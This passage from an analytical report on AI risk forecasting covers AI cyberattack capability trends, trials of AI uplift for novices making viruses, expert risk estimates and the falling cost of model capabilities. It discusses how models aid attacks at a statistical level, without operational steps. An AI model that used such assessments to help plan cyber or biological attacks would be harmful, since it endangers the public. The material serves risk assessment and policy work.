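Neither set of figures covers the full cost of an attack, because an attacker who has found a flaw must still turn it into a working tool and get something out of a real target, perhaps while defenders respond. But a thousand runs cost less than many companies pay for one professional security test, so money is not much of a barrier to this part of the work. Access to the model was the larger barrier in April 2026, but that barrier may not last, since open-weight models were four to seven months behind in tests by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute.

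### Forecasts of AI's progress

AISI has tested what AI models can do in cybersecurity since late 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete about 50% of apprentice-level tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. It also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time.

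AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how its estimate of the trend changed. In November 2025 it thought that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months. AISI stresses that neither curve is a prediction, but anyone planning a defence would have been tempted to extend them. Starting from Sonnet 4.5, they give these time horizons for May 2026, about eight months later:

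16 minutes × 2^(8 ÷ 8) = 32 minutes

16 minutes × 2^(8 ÷ 4.7) = about 52 minutes

By that month, Mythos Preview had completed all six tasks that AISI rated at eight hours or more, succeeding on every attempt. If its time horizon was at least eight hours, the faster trend was too low by a factor of more than nine and the slower one by a factor of 15. The faster trend would have had a model reach eight hours about 15 months later than one did, and the slower trend about two and a half years later.

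These errors are approximate because the starting point is based on one model and there were only six tasks, some without human timings. AISI could not say whether the two April models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Before those models, other measurements had given similar rates. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024, and AISI calculates 4.2 months for software tasks from the results of METR, a research organisation. A forecaster using any of these rates would have expected too little of the April models.

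The budget also makes a large difference. To keep results comparable over time, AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that when testers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex up to 10 million tokens on tasks it had failed, its time horizon at 50% reliability rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. A forecast of what AI can do in an attack therefore needs to specify a level of spending.

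AISI's more realistic tests are cyber ranges, which imitate a small company's network. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. However, the model starts with access to the network, and nobody is defending the network. The results are best read as evidence that a model can complete a long operation, which had been one of the main doubts.

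In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25 to 35%. The campaign that Anthropic reported six months later fitted this forecast well, since people were still directing it. By September 2026 the forecast looked too cautious about the technology, because OpenAI had found that Astra did not need a person to guide each step. This does not settle the matter, because OpenAI's finding was about a model's ability in the company's tests and the Centre had forecast attacks. But any safeguard timed for the ability to arrive in 2027 or later would have been late.

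### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Slayton argued in 2017 that attack and defence need very similar skills, and that defenders have the advantage of complete access to their own systems. She compared the two sides to hunters racing to find the same scattered flaws. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defenders have missed.

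A simple model shows how a fall in the cost of searching could help either side. Suppose a system has *n* flaws, the defender finds and fixes each with probability *d*, and the attacker finds each with probability *a*. If these chances are independent, the probability that the attacker finds at least one unfixed flaw is:

1 − (1 − *a* × (1 − *d*))^*n*

In an invented example, a system has 100 flaws, an attacker finds 2% of them and a defender fixes 10%. The attacker has about an 84% chance of succeeding. If AI raises the share the attacker finds to 50%, that chance falls to about 39% when the defender fixes 99% of the flaws, but rises to over 99% when the defender fixes only 90%. This illustrates why making flaws easier to find is not enough for defenders, who also have to fix nearly all the flaws they find.

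Repairs are slow because people have to write, test and install them without interrupting the work that depends on the software. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the worm appeared. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is mainly about organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, which have the most to lose if attackers speed up before they do. A large software company can use AI on its own code at once, while a small hospital has to wait for its suppliers and then find somebody to install the update.

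Scholars have not agreed on whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds no consensus even about who had the advantage before AI, and *Tipping the Scales* (2025) concludes that the outcome "is not predetermined" and depends partly on decisions about research and deployment. In *Deception and Detection*, Maschmeyer (2026) expects defenders to gain more from automation, because they need to recognise patterns, which AI does well, while attackers need creative deception, which he thinks AI struggles with. He therefore expects states that invest in automated defence to have a growing advantage.

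His forecast has no date, and it depends on skill at deception, which the public tests do not yet measure. AISI's ranges had no defenders to deceive, so Mythos Preview could complete them without being good at deception. AISI is now building ranges with active defences.

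## Forecasts of AI help with biological weapons and the first tests of them

AI help with biology is harder to test than AI hacking, where AISI can give a model a simulated network to attack and count the steps it completes. People still do most of the laboratory work, so the result depends on the person as well as the model. Specialists had argued for years about whether tacit knowledge would keep beginners from doing dangerous biology. Once AI models could answer difficult laboratory questions, specialists had to ask how much of that knowledge a model could replace. Forecasters made numerical estimates of this in 2025, and a laboratory trial has since tested some of them.

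### A risk that depends on a test score

The largest survey on the subject is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's answer was 0.3%.

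The Institute then asked respondents to assume that AI had reached a particular ability by early 2026 and estimate the risk again. One of the 13 abilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. On that assumption, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times the baseline. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

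For any one forecaster, the two answers have to fit together. If *q* is the probability that AI matches the virologists in time, then

baseline risk = *q* × (risk if AI matches them) + (1 − *q*) × (risk if it does not)

A forecaster who answers 0.3% and 1.5% and thinks *q* is 10% must believe the risk is about 0.17% if AI does not match the virologists. The same forecaster can't consistently put *q* above 20%, because the risk without a match would then have to be negative. Group medians don't have to obey this equation exactly, but the survey's other answers fit it, since most respondents did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030.

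Working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top virologists in April 2025, only months after the forecasts were made. The typical forecast was therefore at least five years too late. METR (2026) reports that o3 beat 94% of virology experts on questions from their own specialties.

The condition has therefore come true, but the probabilities are so small that checking the forecast is nearly useless. A year without such an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% if the risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if the risk is 1.5%. Each quiet year is only 1.012 times as likely if the lower figure is right. It would take about 190 quiet years to favour that figure by ten to one.

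It is easier to check whether forecasters changed their minds as their answers implied. Later in 2025, when o3's result had been public for months, the Institute surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the panel's median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the slightly broader question also covered outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage.

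The two panels had a different make-up, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. Still, a fivefold increase should have been visible. The most likely explanation is that the people who answered 1.5% were imagining an AI much more capable than o3. An AI that matched expert virologists seemed a long way off, and they may have assumed it would be better at everything else too. A conditional forecast includes everything the forecaster expects to accompany the condition, so it can't be read as the effect of the test score alone.

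### The expected effect of safeguards

The Institute also asked respondents to assume that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. The median expert put the risk in that case at 1.25%. With two safeguards in place, the estimate fell to 0.4%, removing about nine tenths of the added risk. Under the first safeguard, AI companies would keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Under the second, large economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

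These answers are hard to reconcile with the earlier one. Half of all non-experts being able to make a virus sounds far more alarming than a high score on a test, yet the median estimate of the risk was slightly lower. The difference is too small to mean much, but the answers suggest that respondents generally expected the risk to rise several-fold and did not distinguish finely between scenarios.

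The estimate for safeguards also assumes, contrary to fact, that nobody releases an advanced model as open-weight. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, open-weight models were only months behind the best proprietary ones. Screening DNA orders would still work against someone who used an open-weight model, so in practice more of the protection would have to come from screening.

### A trial with 153 beginners

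The experts' answers depended on a guess about how much a beginner with an AI model could do in a laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this in an uplift trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind. Earlier trials with hands-on laboratory work were short or had ten participants or fewer.

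Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI. Participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that modelled parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

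The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no evidence that AI helped people finish, but so few people finished in either group that it could not rule out a doubling of the success rate.

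The absolute difference between the groups is more informative. It was −1.4 percentage points, and a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly −10 to +7 points. A true increase of 15 points would have been very unlikely to produce this result.

People with AI did better on some of the secondary measures:

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at the easiest core task, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
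| Same task, only people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |
| Chance of success at a typical task, all tasks pooled | 1.4 times as high | – | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

A P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and only the second row meets that standard. With several tasks and two ways of counting participants, one such result could easily be luck. Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing that few people had finished, and its interval includes the possibility of no effect. A modest benefit still seems more likely than none, because the people with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and those who succeeded at the easiest core task tended to do so about six days sooner.

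The trial was easier than reality in some ways, because Active Site provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, because participants could not ask anybody for help or study at home, and they had to stop after eight weeks. Like the Nth Country Experiment, the trial isolated one barrier, but this one proved higher than nearly everyone had expected.

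### What the forecasters had predicted

Parry and colleagues asked their panel to predict the trial's main result before it was known. The trial's designers had also made an assumption about that result so they could decide how many people to recruit.

| Forecaster | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial's designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| 17 virologists, median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
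| 30 superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Whole panel of 77, median | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| *Result* | *6.6%* | *5.2%* | *0.8* |

The panel's median forecast of 27% would have meant about 21 successes among the people with AI, but there were four. The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists, who knew the work best. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

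The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate beginners. They expected nearly a third of people with no experience and no teacher to succeed within eight weeks. People who have had a skill for years may forget how long it took to learn, much as the World Health Organization's smallpox advisers saw nothing exceptional in the skills of a specialised laboratory. The virologists were arguably the most accurate group on the effect of AI itself. Their two medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, close to the trial's pooled estimate of 1.4.

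The forecasts in the Institute's two surveys were wrong in opposite directions. Respondents to the first expected AI to match virologists on a test at least five years later than it did. Respondents to the second, who knew that AI did well on such tests, expected it to help beginners much more than it did.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, although the result had surprised most of them. The panel's other answers help to explain why the change was so small. If half the participants in a future trial succeeded, the median forecaster would put the outbreak risk at 1.3%, compared with 0.3% if only 5% did. The median forecaster thus expected a tenfold rise in laboratory success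 to raise the risk only about fourfold, so the panel evidently thought that other barriers mattered too.

The panel also disagreed widely at first. A quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The range narrowed considerably after they saw the result and each other's answers, though some of them may have been copying each other.

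### Why high scores did not help beginners much

Specialists write the questions in tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, using the right technical terms and including the details that matter. Hong and colleagues point out that a beginner may not know what to ask, which details to give or when an answer is wrong. A test also gives the model a well-defined problem, whereas a beginner may not notice that an experiment has failed.

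The participants' behaviour fits this explanation. Four in ten of the people with AI never showed a model a picture of their work. In the one task where the researchers could check, people who used AI more did no better. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if much of what they lacked was easier to learn by watching than by reading. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

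All this points towards tacit knowledge as the barrier, but a later analysis by SecureBio and RAND complicates that explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, and looked at a planning decision within one of the core tasks. Participants could make this decision entirely on a computer, so a good model should have been most useful there.

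The original analysis may make the shortage of practical skill look more severe than it was. It counted 56 people with AI as having made the right choice, and only 12 of them (21%) completed the task. But many of the 56 had asked for several options at once and then used a wrong one in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical part may have been as high as 41%. The models had often given incorrect advice.

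The 41% is an upper estimate, because the people who planned badly might also have been worse in the laboratory. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes at this task instead of 12. But participants also had to complete two other core tasks, and better advice on this one would not have helped anyone who was stuck on another.

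### The reply that the models were old

The models in the trial were the best available in mid-2025. Participants started with o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and got GPT-5 only two weeks before the end. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect that new trials could find more uplift.

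This is a good reason not to treat the result as a measure of the risk in late 2026. It doesn't show that the risk has risen by any particular amount, since nobody knows how much of the remaining difficulty came from the participants' limited hands-on skill. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case.

The Institute's panel expected slow progress. Its median forecast was that if Active Site repeated the trial, 7% of people with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The forecasters had just learned that their first answers were far too high, and may have overcorrected. If the analysis by SecureBio and RAND is right, the success rate could reach 11% well before 2030.

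Trials are slow compared with the pace at which new models are released. In reflections published by METR, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, notes that companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up. Righetti thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money, and proposes a large trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests are still informative. He also argues that companies should have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they need them. He acknowledges that this schedule doesn't suit a release that cannot be undone, because a trial that finishes after the release comes too late.

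### Later trials and the evidence in late 2026

Most other trials have tested only written work, which is cheaper and safer to test. In a RAND trial with 15 teams, AI models from 2023 made no significant difference to how workable the teams' attack plans were. Later tests of computer-based work have found much larger effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a study with eight sets of tasks in which beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The review concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

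Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran a much larger planning trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with the help of an unreleased model and some without. Those working on biology had to imagine a lone attacker with $7,500, so the trial was about the lowest actor tier. Specialists scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

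The researchers found no material uplift for biological weapons, but did find it for one of the other three kinds of weapon. Amazon then retrained the model and improved its filters, and reports that the model no longer crossed the threshold when retested.

The finding of "no material uplift" does not rule out a smaller improvement. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan with AI from the start and when they used AI to revise a plan they already had. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are the specialists' opinions about what would have worked. The specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans, the lowest share of the four fields. As in the laboratory, a model could explain things well without making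 its users much more capable.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a smaller planning trial with a different baseline. Reflection compared beginners who used its own model, Beam, with beginners who used Kimi K3, an existing model from another company. This is a sensible way to decide whether one more release increases the risk, but if every company does it, small increases can accumulate. If each of ten successive models raised people's success rate by a fifth over the one before, no single comparison would look alarming, but the last model would give about six times the original rate. Reflection says that its trial was too small for statistically significant results and did not test laboratory skill. It has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

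The quicker tests have meanwhile lost much of their value as warnings. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, find that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, although some difficult ones still separate newer models from older ones. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. OpenAI reasons that earlier tests used charts and images chosen for scientific papers and so may have missed the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory results. One of Hong and colleagues' explanations for their own result is similar.

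Models also still seem to fail at longer biological tasks. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that AISI found models better at biology questions but still struggling to complete a design task from beginning to end. This fits the finding by SecureBio and RAND, since choosing correctly among given options is easier than designing something from scratch.

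Nearly all of these trials study beginners, who may not be the most worrying users. The 2026 review suggests that users with some university training in biology could gain more than beginners, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists would mostly gain speed and help with problems outside their own field. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, writes that Anthropic disclosed five cases in September in which scientists had used Claude for worrying research. These cases show that trained people use these models for such research, but they can't be used to measure uplift, because nobody knows what the scientists would have managed without AI. Righetti expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, since experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

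### From a trial result to a number of deaths

Even a perfect trial would only measure what people can do in a laboratory. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tries to convert such a measurement into a risk to society. His model covers attacks by individuals or very small groups that start an epidemic. It is a bottom-up estimate with six inputs, and its general form is a product:

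expected deaths per year = people able to do it × share who try in a year × chance that an attempt starts an epidemic × deaths if it does

AI enters the calculation mainly by raising the number of people who are able. Righetti considers a future AI that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it would have to enable an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts would have to judge the attack plans it helped to write satisfactory. These are his estimates without further safeguards, and the medians from six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the work:

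| | Chance of such an epidemic per year | 90% range | Expected deaths per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, baseline | 0.15% | 0.02–1.4% | 2,000 | 146–35,000 |
| Righetti, with the AI | 1.0% | 0.15–13% | 14,000 | 1,200–305,000 |
| Reviewers, baseline | 0.1% | 0.01–1% | 2,000 | 100–68,000 |
| Reviewers, with the AI | 0.6% | 0.1–3.3% | 8,000 | 550–250,000 |

In Active Site's trial, mid-2025 models fell far short of his first test, although the trial's tasks covered less than he has in mind.

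The reviewers' medians are close to Righetti's, but they support his figures less than independent estimates would, because the reviewers were commenting on his report and had seen his reasoning. Righetti also drew on a forecasting survey for some of his inputs. The ranges are more informative than the medians, since for the future AI, the top of the reviewers' range for deaths is about 450 times the bottom.

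Such wide ranges are normal when a forecaster multiplies several uncertain numbers. If six inputs could each be wrong by a factor of three, independently of each other, the product would typically be uncertain by a factor of about 15 in either direction. If all six errors were in the same direction, the product would be wrong by a factor of more than 700. The forecasters of the atomic bomb had this problem with only two numbers, and they could measure one of them once they had some uranium-235, whereas nobody can measure how many people would attempt an attack that has never happened.

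Righetti writes that any single assessment relies heavily on subjective judgement, and that specialists have reached very different conclusions with similar models of other risks. His estimate leaves out attacks by states and weapons that don't spread from person to person. He offers it as one input to decisions and has put a version online so that readers can try their own assumptions.

The model is still useful for showing what a decision depends on. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year in his own estimate at about $100 billion, the threshold for severe harm that he takes from OpenAI's framework. Using the reviewers' medians gives 6,000 additional deaths, worth about $50 billion at the same rate. The estimates differ by a factor of two, which is far less than the uncertainty in either, but enough to put the same AI model on different sides of the threshold.

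## How fast the price of a given AI capability falls

Anyone who uses AI for a dangerous project has to pay for the AI and for everything else the project needs, such as equipment, materials and skilled people. Most of the beginners in Active Site's trial failed even though they got the best models for free, so the other costs alone can decide whether a project succeeds. The price of the AI is easier to track than those other costs, because companies publish what they charge and outside researchers test what the models can do.

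The cost of training a leading model for the first time (the first-build cost) is rising, but the cost of later training another model to the same level (the follower cost) is falling. Most users pay only the cost of running a model, which is far lower than the cost of training one and has also been falling for a fixed level of ability.

### Training a leading model

The cost of training the most advanced AI models is growing about 3.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. The computing used to train them has grown fivefold a year since 2020, but better chips have offset part of the added cost.

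In 2024 Epoch AI had estimated that the cost of the largest training runs was growing more slowly, by 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% range from 2.0 to 3.1. It forecast that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Using Epoch AI's database, Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the record cost of a training run rose only about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars. The record roughly doubled each year, whereas at 3.5-fold a year it would have grown more than 60-fold. The billion-dollar forecast could still come true. All these figures are estimates, because the leading companies rarely disclose how much computing they use.

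They also leave out most of the first-build cost, because they cover only the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs of released models. Much of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Companies have been able to pay such sums without a government's help. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though that probably includes running its models for customers.

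### Training to the same level later

Later developers need less computing to reach a given level of capability, because methods and training data improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes an estimate that the computing needed halved about every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023 (95% range 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

Newer estimates are higher but vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, and finds that published estimates run from 1.1 to 300. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calculates 16- to 60-fold a year for models of 2023 to 2025. It forecasts about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

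Such ranges are too wide to predict when a capability will reach a given price. Suppose a model cost $100 million to train. If the cost of matching it falls tenfold a year, another developer can match it for $1 million after two years. If the cost halves each year, reaching $1 million takes nearly seven years, and if it falls fiftyfold a year, about 14 months.

Who benefits from the falling price depends partly on why it falls. Better data probably accounts for much of the fall, and some of that data comes from stronger models, because a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one. A developer who catches up this way needs access to the leader's model. Epoch AI describes experiments in which a newer type of model cut the computing needed about sixfold in small training runs, but 26-fold in runs 30 times as large. If that pattern holds generally, small groups save less than large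 companies, and the average rate overstates how quickly small groups will be able to afford training.

Followers can also skip some of the failed experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that trail the leaders, spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing in about a year. Denain and Wu reasoned that such companies should put a larger share of their spending into final training runs, since they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax did, at 23% compared with OpenAI's 10%, but Z.ai's share was only 12%, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Both had far smaller budgets than OpenAI, but no small group could have matched even those budgets.

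### Running a model

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. For the most cost-effective models, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. The rate depended heavily on the score. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price fell 1.7-fold a year for the lowest band of scores and 31-fold for the highest. They attribute about a threefold annual fall to better software, and the rest to cheaper chips and competition.

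Over the same period, the cost of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models are larger and produce more text as they reason. Prices therefore fall only for users who are content with last year's level of ability.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline, using an index that covers models across the whole market, not just the cheapest at each level. Adjusted for quality, the price per token fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% range from roughly 10% to 59%. It did not fall between January and July 2026. YipitData, which tracks what customers pay, similarly found a drop of only 6% in the first five months of 2026.

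An attacker would look for the cheapest model that is good enough, so studies that track the cheapest models are more relevant to misuse. One that Zhu cites, by Emberson and Roodman, finds that the cost of completing a task has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's own data do not establish that the cost per task fell at all, but they cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that finding. The price falls in steps as new models arrive, and two months of 2025 account for half the total change in the index. The flat half-year is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting slowdown than it looks.

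### A price series for exam questions

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. GPT-4 scored 86% on it in March 2023, and Epoch AI recorded the price of models that have matched that score since:

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | $7.50 |
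| 23 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | $2.19 |
| 5 February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.18 |

The price of the AI capability fell 208-fold in 23 months, halving about every three months. By comparison, the price of writing a base of DNA took 11 years to fall 27-fold. The AI price fell unevenly, however. A forecaster who extended the trend of the first eight months would have predicted a price of about $2.60 for February 2025, about 14 times the actual price.

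The series probably exaggerates the real saving. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that its earlier price data don't account for how many tokens newer models use to reason, and that developers may have tuned cheap models to do well on benchmarks. In its example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, one model needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in April 2025, and another needed only 5 million in December. The later model's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

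A cheap model can also match an expensive one at some tasks and not at others. In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna at a fifth of the price of GPT-5.5, the flagship it had released eleven weeks earlier. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares the two on 23 benchmarks. Luna scored higher on nine, including most of those that test professional work, but on a test of recalling details from very long texts it scored 41% and GPT-5.5 scored 82%. An average price trend therefore cannot show when a particular dangerous capability will become cheap.

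### Wider access and stronger leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why cheaper training does not simply let everyone catch up. In their model, a developer invests *i* dollars, and the performance *p* of the resulting AI is:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

The function *f*ₕ converts dollars into computing power and depends on the price of chips. The function *f*ₐ converts computing power into performance and depends on the quality of the software. Over time, chips get cheaper and software gets better, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given sum buys more performance, so the actors with the most money move further ahead.

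Training a program to sort photographs by what they show, with 93% accuracy on a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Someone with $5 could then train such a program, but a company with $1,000 could afford 200 times as much training.

If the cost of a fixed level falls by a factor of *k* each year, an actor with budget *b* reaches the level of a leader with budget *B* after a delay of:

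delay in years = log(*B* ÷ *b*) ÷ log *k*

The cost of the photograph program fell by a factor of about 3.8 each year. At that rate, an actor with a thousandth of the leader's budget would be about five years behind. The delay stays the same if neither budget changes, but leaders have been raising theirs. If costs fall tenfold each year and the leader multiplies its spending by 3.5 each year while the smaller actor's budget stays fixed, the delay grows by about six and a half months every year.

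Pilz and colleagues point out that the leaders' advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits were over 99% accurate by the early 2000s, and more money could hardly improve them. The basic model assumes that people can use only the AI they train themselves. In practice they can also pay for access to a company's model, steal a model or download an open-weight one, so the delay can be much shorter than the formula gives.

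### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the earliest closed model that matched an open-weight model on the same tests, then comparing release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this with 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on the short tasks and one from the previous November on the long simulated attacks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measured the same model on a general index and found a shorter lag.

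| Published | What the tests covered | Who measured it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | Epoch AI | 3 |
| December 2025 | General ability | AISI, from outside data | 4–8 |
| May 2026 | General ability | Epoch AI | 4 |
| June 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 only | yaroslavvb | 3.4 |
| July 2026 | Cyberattack | AISI | 4–7 |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | Epoch AI | About 7 |
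| October 2026 | Cyberattack | Epoch AI | 6–7 |

The lag has not clearly grown or shrunk. AISI found that the lag for cyberattacks had shortened from its range of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, but on Epoch AI's general index the lag was a month longer in 2026 than in 2025. The lag differs between tests by at least as much as it has changed over time.

Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. It finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

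Open-weight models may take longer than four months to equal today's best closed model, even if their average lag is four months. The average gap on Epoch AI's index was 8 points in early 2026, which is nearly seven months of progress at the leading models' recent rate of 14 points a year. This is longer than the lag probably because the lag is measured back from the day an open-weight model appears, while closed models keep improving until the next open-weight model arrives. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, assessed GLM-5.2 as probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

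Once someone has released a model's weights, money is hardly a barrier to using it. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for comparable closed models. Some people do not need to rent computing power. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI from at most a year earlier.

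### The case that dangerous capabilities will spread

Pilz and colleagues expect the companies that spend the most on training to encounter most dangerous capabilities first, because those capabilities probably require high performance. As costs fall, more developers can train a model with the same capability, which makes it harder for them to coordinate and more likely that at least one is careless or malicious. Pilz and colleagues allow for exceptions, since a specialised model that needs little computing might have a dangerous capability before any large model does.

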